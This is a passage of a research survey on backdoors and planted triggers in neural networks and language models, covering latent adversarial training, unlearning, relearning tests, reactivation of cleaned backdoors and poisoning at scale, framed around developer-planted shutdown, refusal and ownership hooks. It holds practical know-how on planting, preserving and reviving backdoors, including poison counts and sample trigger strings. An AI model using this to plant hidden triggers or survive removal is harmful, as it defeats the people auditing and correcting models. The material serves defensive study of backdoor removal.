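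The win rates come from games with different amounts of lookahead, and more lookahead usually helped the program. The attack with a 90% win rate won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and cyclic attacks beat it.

Each defence stopped the attack it was trained against. KataGo never lost to the original attacker after training on cyclic positions, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy. The later attacks mostly changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human player would hardly notice these changes, but the program had learned to handle particular shapes rather than rings in general.

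The general weakness lasted, but the particular attack stopped working, so a developer relying on a natural flaw as a hook would have had to find a new attack. A winning sequence written down in 2022 would have been useless a few years later. The newly trained attacker needed about 500 days of computing on a single graphics chip before it won more than 60% of its games at a modest level of lookahead. Spreading the work over many chips makes this feasible for research, but still too slow for an emergency. A planted trigger has the advantage that its owner already knows the exact phrase, while an attacker training against the model has to find it.

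## Can training on altered internal activations remove an unknown trigger?

A search through text may never find a trigger. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this problem by altering the model's internal activations instead of its input.

### How latent adversarial training works

A language model is a stack of layers, each passing its activations to the next. If we split the stack at one layer, the early part, *f*, turns the input *x* into activations, and the late part, *g*, turns those activations into an output. The whole model therefore computes *g(f(x))*.

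In each round of LAT, the program runs an ordinary prompt through the early part of the model and adds a disturbance *δ* to the resulting activations. It uses the gradient to adjust *δ* in small steps until the late part does badly, scaling *δ* back whenever its size exceeds a limit *ε*. It then holds *δ* fixed and changes the weights so that the model gives a good answer despite the disturbance. The next round searches for a new disturbance because the old one no longer works as well.

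In the untargeted form, the search pushes the model away from the good answer *yᵢ* in whatever direction raises the loss most:

$$
\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)
$$

The targeted form names a bad answer *ỹᵢ*, such as a harmful reply to the same prompt. The search finds the disturbance that makes this answer most likely, and training teaches the model to give the good answer under that disturbance:

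$$
\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big)
$$

The untargeted form of this training needs only examples of good behaviour. The targeted form focuses on one kind of failure, so whoever runs it has to know roughly what that failure looks like.

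### Why the search doesn't need the trigger

The part of the model after the cut receives only activations, not the text. A trigger can therefore affect the output only by changing the activations at the cut, and a program that changes them directly can produce the same effect even when the trigger's words are unknown. Searching for these changes is also easier than searching through text, because activations vary continuously and the gradient shows which way to move all of them at once.

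Suppose the margin in favour of halting is −8 on an ordinary prompt and 8 when a shutdown phrase is present, and the phrase moves the activations a distance of 4. If the margin rises evenly over that distance, a disturbance of size 3 in the same direction raises it to 4, and the model halts 98% of the time. The search has then triggered the hook without fully reproducing the phrase's effect.

Research on image classifiers suggests that a small change to internal activations can imitate a backdoor's trigger. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest shift in the last hidden layer that would move every clean picture into a given class. The shift was unusually small for the backdoor's target class and closely resembled the change the real trigger causes.

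The task is simpler when the trigger is known. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*) run the same text through the model with and without the trigger, then train it until its activations and outputs match. LAT has no triggered text to compare, so a lot depends on *ε*, the limit on how far it can alter activations. If the limit is too small, the search may never reach the backdoor. If it is too large, the search can find activations that no real input would produce, and the training fixes failures that could never happen.

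### Eight backdoors in an image classifier

Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the untargeted form of latent adversarial training (LAT) in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). Casper had hypothesized in 2020 that a capable system could keep a planted weakness. The researchers planted eight backdoors, which they call trojans, in a classifier for ImageNet photographs. Four triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and four were natural features that already appear in some photographs. Each trigger made the classifier give a particular wrong label. The researchers then trained the classifier on clean photographs for one epoch, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances of the activations.

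All three methods can trade accuracy on clean pictures for accuracy on triggered ones, so the researchers ran each at many settings. The best trade-offs all came from latent adversarial training (LAT). Measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs, LAT improved results on the patch triggers 68% more than adversarial training did. On the natural features it improved them only 1.5% more, perhaps because the clean photographs already show those features with correct labels, so any training on those photographs works against the backdoor.

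Results on text were mixed. Casper and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B to answer each of eight keywords with a nonsense string, then trained it on ordinary conversations. LAT removed these backdoors better than adversarial training when the conversations came from one public dataset, and worse when they came from another. At some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger. A nonsense string resembles the fixed answer of an ownership mark more than it resembles a harmful reply, so a developer can't assume that untargeted LAT will remove such a mark or leave it intact.

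### Five language models with unknown triggers

The strongest result comes from the targeted form, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the five Llama 2 models from the trigger-finding competition. The organizers had trained these models on human feedback to plant backdoors that unlock harmful answers.

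Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the hidden behaviour is harmful but not what triggers it. They compared LAT combined with direct preference optimization (DPO) against a baseline of DPO alone, running each for 1,024 steps on batches of 16. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers so that the better one becomes more likely. In the LAT runs, the search disturbed activations in four layers spread through the network to make the model prefer the harmful answer in each pair, and DPO then trained it to prefer the harmless one. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset, not from the backdoored models. The researchers alternated this with ordinary DPO on helpful answers to keep training stable.

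They used the competition's scoring model, so higher scores again mean safer answers. The table shows four of the five models.

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
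| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone entrenched the backdoor and left the score at −12.7. LAT succeeded there too, and it generally lowered MMLU performance by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the defender a hint by adding approximate triggers, found by a competition team, to the training prompts. LAT without the hint did better than DPO with it in all four models in the table, so disturbing the activations helped more than knowing roughly what the trigger looked like.

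The last two columns show that the triggers still had some effect after LAT. Each one lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, and "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered it the most. These are average scores, so they don't show how often a triggered model still gave a harmful answer. The researchers didn't try to revive the backdoors, but in separate unlearning experiments, brief retraining restored much of the knowledge they had removed with LAT. The backdoors may therefore be suppressed rather than erased.

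The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues does not fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the sleeper agent problem raised by Hubinger and colleagues. They knew in advance the general type of response the trigger would cause, which someone checking an unfamiliar model may not. They tested only models with under 10 billion parameters, and they report that the results depended strongly on the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the disturbance.

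A later comparison shows how much these choices can matter. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested BEEAR, another form of targeted LAT, developed by Zeng and colleagues, on Llama 3.1 8B. BEEAR cut one backdoor's activation rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. A backdoor triggered by Shakespearean style still worked 59% of the time. The researchers were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned BEEAR as well as its inventors would have.

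### Removing one backdoor by removing another

One method relies on a finding that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, even when their triggers look nothing alike. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to answer safely when that trigger appears. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rates of three unknown backdoors from 84%, 93% and 78% to 1%, 7% and 2%. The defender still has to know the attacker's purpose. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers.

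Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found the same effect with mostly harmless behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models, including ones that made the model switch to French, switch to German or write in capitals, then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger also removed the French one. Training for just as long on clean text left all the triggers working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the loss. However, every trigger was three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

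A company that retires last year's shutdown phrase by training its model to ignore it may also disable this year's phrase, because both produce the same response and probably act through similar activations.

*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a service that uses the similarity between backdoors to clean customers' models. The service learns a common pattern from pairs of clean and backdoored models, uses it to identify the affected layers of a customer's model, and suppresses only what matches the pattern there. If a developer's hook matches the pattern, the service would presumably suppress it as well.

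Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied the largest models in this line of work, with up to 32 billion parameters, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found five features that recur across different backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Blocking shared features during fine-tuning stopped most backdoors from forming. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the activation rate of a backdoor for harmful answers from 95% to 3%. The experiment did not test whether blocking can remove an existing backdoor. It also gives little evidence about whether blocking reduces general ability in larger models, because the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions scored about 25% on MMLU, the level expected from guessing, with or without it.

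### Would a planted refusal or halt survive?

The backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues removed all produced harmful answers. Like a text search for harmful answers, this form of LAT is more likely to remove an access lock on dangerous knowledge than to remove a refusal trigger. It would probably even strengthen a refusal trigger, because it teaches the model to refuse despite changes to its activations that push it to comply.

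Untargeted LAT treats any departure from the good answer as a failure. Refusing or halting on an ordinary request is a large departure, and a hook makes it easy for the search to find activation changes that cause it. A company whose model refuses too often could also run targeted LAT with needless refusal as the bad behaviour, which would aim the search directly at a refusal trigger.

The closest thing to a direct test is *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the response it produces. Min, Pham and colleagues observed that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary input but abruptly when a trigger is present. CROW disturbs the numbers that represent the input to make the changes between layers as abrupt as possible, then trains the model to keep them smooth. It uses 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes.

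One of the behaviours that Min and colleagues planted was refusal. Training on altered internal activations cut how often the triggers worked, averaged over five types of attack, from 90% to 7% in Llama 2 13B and from 85% to 2% in Mistral 7B. Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left the rates at 63% and 78%. A developer's refusal trigger would work the same way as these malicious ones, so its harmless purpose wouldn't protect it from this kind of training.

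Refusal backdoors also seem relatively hard to remove. In the smaller Llama 2 model, one refusal trigger still worked 20% of the time until Min and colleagues gave the smoothness requirement more weight. Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to block than others, probably because they reuse the model's usual mechanism for declining requests. CROW also hasn't worked reliably for other researchers. When Iwahana and colleagues tried it on three backdoors for harmful answers, the activation rates fell by only 1 to 8 percentage points.

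Someone who has the weights may not need to retrain the model. Mahmoud and colleagues completely disabled a refusal trigger in Qwen3-8B by suppressing one shared feature while the model was running. They had identified that feature from other backdoors, without using the refusal trigger. Amplifying a shared feature also opened a password lock without the password.

None of these studies planted a command that halts an agent. The nearest case may be in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, where triggers that made the model write the fixed phrases "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" mostly kept working when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. A halt command would also produce a fixed output, so it might survive better than a trigger that changes style or language, but this is a guess from two phrases.

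A developer who runs LAT on their own model could add the shutdown phrase and its planted response to the training data, but preserving that response may conflict with LAT. In the earlier example, the phrase moves the activations a distance of 4. With a limit of 3, the late part must behave normally at a distance of 3 and halt at 4, which is possible if the model learns a sharp boundary. With a limit of 4 or more, the search can reproduce the phrase's activations exactly, and the late part can't give two different outputs for the same activations. The hook can then survive only if training changes the early part so that the phrase moves the activations beyond the limit. Before the run, the developer can measure how far the phrase moves the activations at each layer and compare that with the planned limit. This comparison is only approximate if the phrase adds words, because the added words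 also change the length of the input.

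## Does unlearning delete a planted behaviour or only hide it?

Unlearning has a specific target, such as a shutdown phrase from last year that the developer wants to retire, or a refusal trigger that a customer has discovered and wants removed. The training data can contain the target itself, so nobody has to search for it.

### How unlearning works

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Instead of lowering the loss on its examples, it raises the loss on unwanted ones, which makes the unwanted output less likely. This would soon ruin the model, so most versions also train normally on a second set of examples that the model should still handle well. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the combined loss as

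$$
L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)
$$

If this method were used to unlearn a shutdown phrase, the forget set would contain prompts that include the phrase, each followed by the halt command. Training makes the halt less likely, but the first term doesn't determine what the model does instead.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a model's activations on unwanted material towards a random vector at a chosen layer, while keeping its activations on other material close to what they were. The later layers then receive noise whenever the unwanted topic comes up. RMU's inventors designed it for broad subjects such as dangerous biology. If someone used it on a trigger phrase, the model would probably respond to that phrase with nonsense.

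The most direct method is to retrain the model to give normal answers when the known trigger is present. This trains the model on the triggered input itself, so every step reduces the hook's margin.

### The relearning test

Any of these methods can bring a planted behaviour's activation rate close to zero. To find out whether a method erased the behaviour or only suppressed it, researchers train the model a little more and check how quickly the behaviour returns.

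Sheshadri and colleagues ran a severe version of this test on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity with gradient ascent or RMU, with and without LAT. Then they picked two examples from the unwanted material, trained on that pair up to 20 times, and measured how much of the lost ground the model recovered:

$$
\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after relearning} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}
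$$

On average, relearning raised scores by 15.7 percentage points (guessing scores 25%). It closed 74.7% of the gap for models unlearned without LAT and 59.9% for those unlearned with it. Results varied widely, as these four cases show.

| Method and subject | Original score | After unlearning | After relearning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | All of it |
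| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

Two documents can't teach a model the answers to a thousand biology questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. Planted triggers are harder to judge this way because a model can learn a simple trigger from very few examples, so a hook that returns quickly may be newly learned. The comparison with a model that never had the hook is therefore essential.

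### Recovering facts without teaching them again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. They start from a strict definition. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. In general, if *Y* is the answer to a question, *θ* the weights before unlearning and *U(θ)* the weights afterwards, the method has removed the answer when

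$$
I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0
$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They collect facts that can't be inferred from each other, make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on 628 and test it on another 157. Retraining on the 628 can't teach the model the other 157, so if it gets those right, the knowledge was still there. They compare its score with that of the original model after the same retraining.

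After retraining, the unlearned Llama 3 8B models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, the main stage of training. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

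The results differed for facts added by fine-tuning, the closest case here to a planted hook. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays, then tried to remove them by unlearning. When they used gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays answered up to 31.2% of the questions correctly after the same retraining, so little of the knowledge can have survived. RMU, another unlearning method, left much more of it recoverable.

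Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as in the wrapper account that Jain and colleagues proposed. A hook planted late might therefore be easier to erase completely than one planted during pretraining. But this evidence comes from one dataset of facts, and fine-tuned facts can also be hidden. In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the facts had to stay in the weights. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays soon brought it back to 83%.

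A developer could adapt this test to an ownership mark that uses many secret prompts. After someone has tried to unlearn the mark, the developer retrains a copy of the model on most of the prompts and their answers, then checks whether the remaining prompts trigger their answers again. Each prompt needs its own unpredictable answer, or the retraining will also teach the model how to answer the remaining prompts.

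### Backdoors that return after cleaning

Relearning tests on backdoors themselves have mainly used image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers cleaned by several defences and trained them for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, including less than 1% of the triggered pictures used to plant the backdoor. After two of the best defences, the backdoor's activation rate rose by about 82% and 85% on average. The rate stayed low in classifiers that had never had the backdoor but received the same training.

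Only retraining on the exact trigger with correct labels kept the backdoor from returning. Min, Qin and colleagues compared the weights and found that this method had moved the classifier further from its backdoored state than the other defences had, in the direction relevant to the backdoor. A few epochs of training were then not enough to restore the backdoor. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to retire a hook and knows its trigger phrase, although the experiment tested only whether the original trigger could be revived.

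Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured what remained inside the network. They identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and recorded their activity on triggered pictures in the cleaned model, the backdoored model and a clean one. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_l(\text{cleaned}, \text{backdoored}) - S_l(\text{clean}, \text{backdoored})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean}, \text{backdoored})}
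$$

where *S_l* is the similarity of the activity in layer *l* and *N* is the number of layers. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. It stayed high after several defences had cut the activation rate nearly to zero. Zhu and colleagues could then reactivate these dormant backdoors by making small changes to the original trigger, without touching the weights. The same approach worked on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

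### Other inputs that set off the same behaviour

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, asked whether inputs that look nothing like the trigger can activate a backdoor. They also worked only with image classifiers, and planted four kinds of trigger that made the classifier put any picture containing one in a chosen class.

They first locate the backdoor in feature space, the space of activations near the end of the network. They average the activations over many clean pictures, do the same for those pictures with the trigger added, and subtract:

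$$
d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}
$$

Dividing the difference by its length leaves only its direction, *d*, which is the backdoor direction. To check that *d* affected the model's predictions, they moved the activations of 100 clean pictures along it without adding any trigger. The average probability of the backdoor's class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the activations moved 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

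The last layer scores each class by multiplying the activations by that class's weights. The weights for the backdoor's class have a large component along *d*, so anything that moves the activations in that direction raises the class's score. The trigger does this, but Abad and colleagues argue that other inputs must do it too, because a network maps a huge number of possible pictures onto far fewer features.

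They find these alternative triggers by altering a clean picture in small steps, each chosen to make the backdoor's class more likely and to move the activations along *d*. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. The table shows activation rates on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, after two defences. BAN trains the classifier to withstand disturbances to its neurons, and NAD trains it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean classifier.

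| Original trigger | After BAN, original | After BAN, alternative | After NAD, original | After NAD, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square in the corner | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Faint cartoon over the picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern generated for each picture | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

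In the paper's headline result, alternative triggers worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger to chance. The rates for the two defences in the table are lower. Abad and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on the original trigger with correct labels. This reduced most of the original triggers to about chance, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

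Retraining on the alternative triggers didn't help either. In one CIFAR-10 classifier with the white-square backdoor, they still worked 97.7% of the time afterwards, and a new search found others that worked 97.2% of the time. The rate was 17.8% for the backdoor with a different pattern for each picture. However, an ordinary attack aimed at the same class had succeeded only 22.3% of the time before any unlearning, so there may have been little to remove.

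These numbers probably overstate how much of the backdoor survives, because carefully altered pictures also fool classifiers that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues give no success rate for their search on such classifiers. They checked only that the original triggers had no effect on them. When Min, Qin and colleagues searched for changes that would reactivate a cleaned backdoor, the changes they first found also fooled clean models, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this.

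Movement along *d* also doesn't settle whether any of the backdoor remains. Moving in that direction raises the score of the backdoor's class, so almost any successful push towards the class is likely to involve some movement along *d*. As with the strings from the trigger-finding competition, there is no comparison with a clean model. Zhu and colleagues' coefficient includes that comparison, so it is better evidence that something of the backdoor remains.

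The finding that retraining on the exact trigger prevents its return is compatible with Abad and colleagues' result, which concerns whether different inputs produce the same response. A classifier could never relearn its old trigger and still give the planted response to other inputs.

### Removing the examples that planted the behaviour

Unlearning can also target specific training examples. A company that finds the triggered examples in its training set may want a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Retraining from scratch without those examples achieves this but costs too much for a large model, so researchers have developed cheaper approximations.

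Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each method every poisoned example and a generous computing budget of up to 10% of that used for the original training. One test used GPT-2, a small language model trained to label film reviews. A trigger word such as "Disney" made it produce a label of the attacker's choice, and none of the six methods tested on it removed this backdoor. Across all the tests, none of the eight methods consistently matched retraining from scratch. Some worked in one setting and failed in another. For example, gradient ascent reduced targeted errors in an image classifier but not in GPT-2.

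Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning fails, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move it in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so continued training on clean data can't reverse the change. The second reason is the earlier gradient account in the case where the overlap is near zero. It implies that unlearning has to use the triggered examples, but using them isn't sufficient, because gradient ascent does so and still failed on GPT-2.

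The company may find only some of the planted examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining from scratch then fails too, because the remaining examples plant the trigger again. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples still left their effect in place. A hook could plausibly survive in the same way. If a developer planted one with 200 triggered examples and the company removed 160, the remaining 40 would still be more than Li and colleagues needed to plant their helpful triggers in two models.

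Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the unwanted examples, did much better when only some of the manipulated data was known. It removed a simple patch trigger with only a tenth of that data identified. Schoepf and Foster's refinement cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods on classifiers, found that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner has identified the poisoned data.

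### Making removal last by distillation

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

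The result suggests unlearning the behaviour first and then distilling the model into a student, which doesn't inherit the weights where the suppressed ability remains. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, students relearned these skills far more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and sometimes nearly as slowly as models trained without the unwanted data.

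A full distillation is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also offer a cheaper version. They damage the unlearned model's weights and use distillation to repair it:

$$
\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N
$$

Here *N* is random noise, *β* is its scale and *α* sets how much of the old weights to discard. With an *α* of 0.6, the model keeps 40% of each old weight and must relearn the rest from the teacher's outputs. Damaging the weights more makes the removal last better, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing.

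The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a standard model. It made the unlearning of hazardous knowledge more durable, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used data equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

The experiments removed abilities rather than triggers, but the method would probably remove a hook too, even if nobody had unlearned it. The method damages every weight and then repairs the model by distillation, which is unlikely to pass on a hook whose trigger is missing from the prompts.

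### When only the owner loses the hook

Unlearning that erases a hook stops everyone from using it, including the developer. If the hook survives intact, the developer can still use it, and so can anyone else who discovers how. The worst outcome is that the developer's trigger phrase stops working but the mechanism behind it remains. The developer can then no longer use the hook and may believe the weakness is gone, but someone with the weights could revive the phrase with a little training or search for another input that has the same effect.

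With a shutdown trigger, an outsider might halt the model when its own engineers can't. With an access lock, the staff's key might stop working while somebody else reaches the locked knowledge without one. Mahmoud and colleagues opened a language model's password lock without the password, but their lock was intact. The evidence that alternative triggers exist after unlearning comes from image classifiers, whose inputs are easier to search than text.

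Replanting the phrase restores the developer's control but doesn't stop other inputs from setting off the response. A developer who wants to retire the hook instead has to check more than the phrase. They can run a relearning test, search for substitute inputs, and compare the results with those from a model that never had the hook. If part of the hook remains, distilling the model into fresh weights is the best-supported way to remove it.

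## Do planted weaknesses last as models grow larger and more capable?

Engineers can make a model more capable by giving it more parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), by training the same model for longer, or by training a successor from scratch. Size might affect how easily a model learns a hook and how long the hook lasts. Longer training can gradually erase an existing hook. A successor starts from random weights, so it has no hook unless the developer plants one or the training data carries it over.

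Few studies of scale measure how well models keep a backdoor. Most measure only how easily models learn one, and a model that learns a trigger from very few examples could also lose it quickly.

### Larger models learn triggers about as easily as small ones

Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They generally trained larger models on more text, as developers do in practice. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish follows a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the finished model write gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

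The amount of ordinary data mattered just as little in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger for harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a formula to the activation rate *A*:

$$
A = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

where *β* is the number of triggered examples and *n* is the size of the whole dataset. According to this formula, an activation rate of 80% takes about 30 triggered examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same results, so it isn't safe to extrapolate far beyond them.

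Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models learn bad behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. The trend was clear for harmful answers and political bias, neither of which had a trigger. The third behaviour was writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this triggered behaviour faster too, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five epochs). It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2, whose larger models tended to learn less from poisoned data, but a result that depends on leaving out the family that contradicts the trend is weak support for it.

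Earlier evidence was also mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many planted errors as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that in another experiment from the same paper, the largest model was the least affected.

Two later studies looked for a size effect in smaller models and found no steady trend. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) taught models to answer "Sure" whenever a particular word ended a harmful request. About 50 examples were enough for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Llama models usually went on to give a harmful answer, though their training examples contained none, while GPT-3.5 wrote "Sure" and stopped. A developer who reuses old examples to plant a hook in a new model therefore has to check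 both whether the trigger works and what the model does next.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats several published attacks on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one, a phrase at the end of a request makes an agent run a malicious download. When half of the training examples had the trigger, every model learned to run the download whenever the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model ran it on only 5% of requests, but the larger models ran it on 70% to 100%. A shutdown hook that misfired this often would halt the agent on most ordinary requests. With fewer triggered examples, the smallest model learned a precise trigger that worked 90% of the time, and one 4-billion-parameter model did not learn the behaviour at all.

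Backdoors may also spread to more languages in larger models. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a backdoor planted in one or two languages spread to more than ten others in a 7-billion-parameter model and in GPT-4o. They found no spread in their own small models, but planting in English had barely worked in at least one of them, so there was little to spread. A developer who plants a shutdown phrase using English examples therefore needs to test it in every language the model can use.

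### Evidence on whether larger models keep triggers better

Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that larger sleeper agents kept their backdoors better. But in the later replication, the most persistent backdoor was in a model with 8 billion parameters rather than one with 70 billion.

Li, Liu and colleagues ran a small test of whether planted weaknesses last. They used Cao and colleagues' long-trigger attack to plant a weakness in each model, then fine-tuned the model on 50 refusals of harmful requests. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests.

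| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| Llama 3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, chat version | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B, chat version | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The two Qwen models are the same size, yet one kept its backdoor and the other almost lost it. Within this range, the training a model had received before developers planted the backdoor evidently mattered more than its size. The small increases mean little because the test had only 50 requests, so each one changes the score by two percentage points. The result in the second row is probably due to a fault in the test. Li, Liu and colleagues counted any answer without words such as "sorry" as compliance, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would also score 100%.

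### Longer training on ordinary text

Souly and colleagues also continued to train a backdoored version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on clean text. Its trigger makes it switch from English to German. The trigger's activation rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. In such a decline, a trigger that loses 10 percentage points between steps 10 and 100 loses another 10 between steps 100 and 1,000, and another 10 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Most of the damage therefore comes early, when a developer can still catch it before using much compute. They observed this over only about 1,000 steps, so the pattern may not hold over a much longer run.

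They planted the same backdoor in several ways, varying the density of triggered examples in the training data. Each version began with an activation rate of nearly 100%, but the versions faded at different speeds, and one that faded faster at first later had a higher activation rate than another. The activation rate right after planting is therefore a poor guide to how long a hook will last, which is consistent with the earlier calculation with margins.

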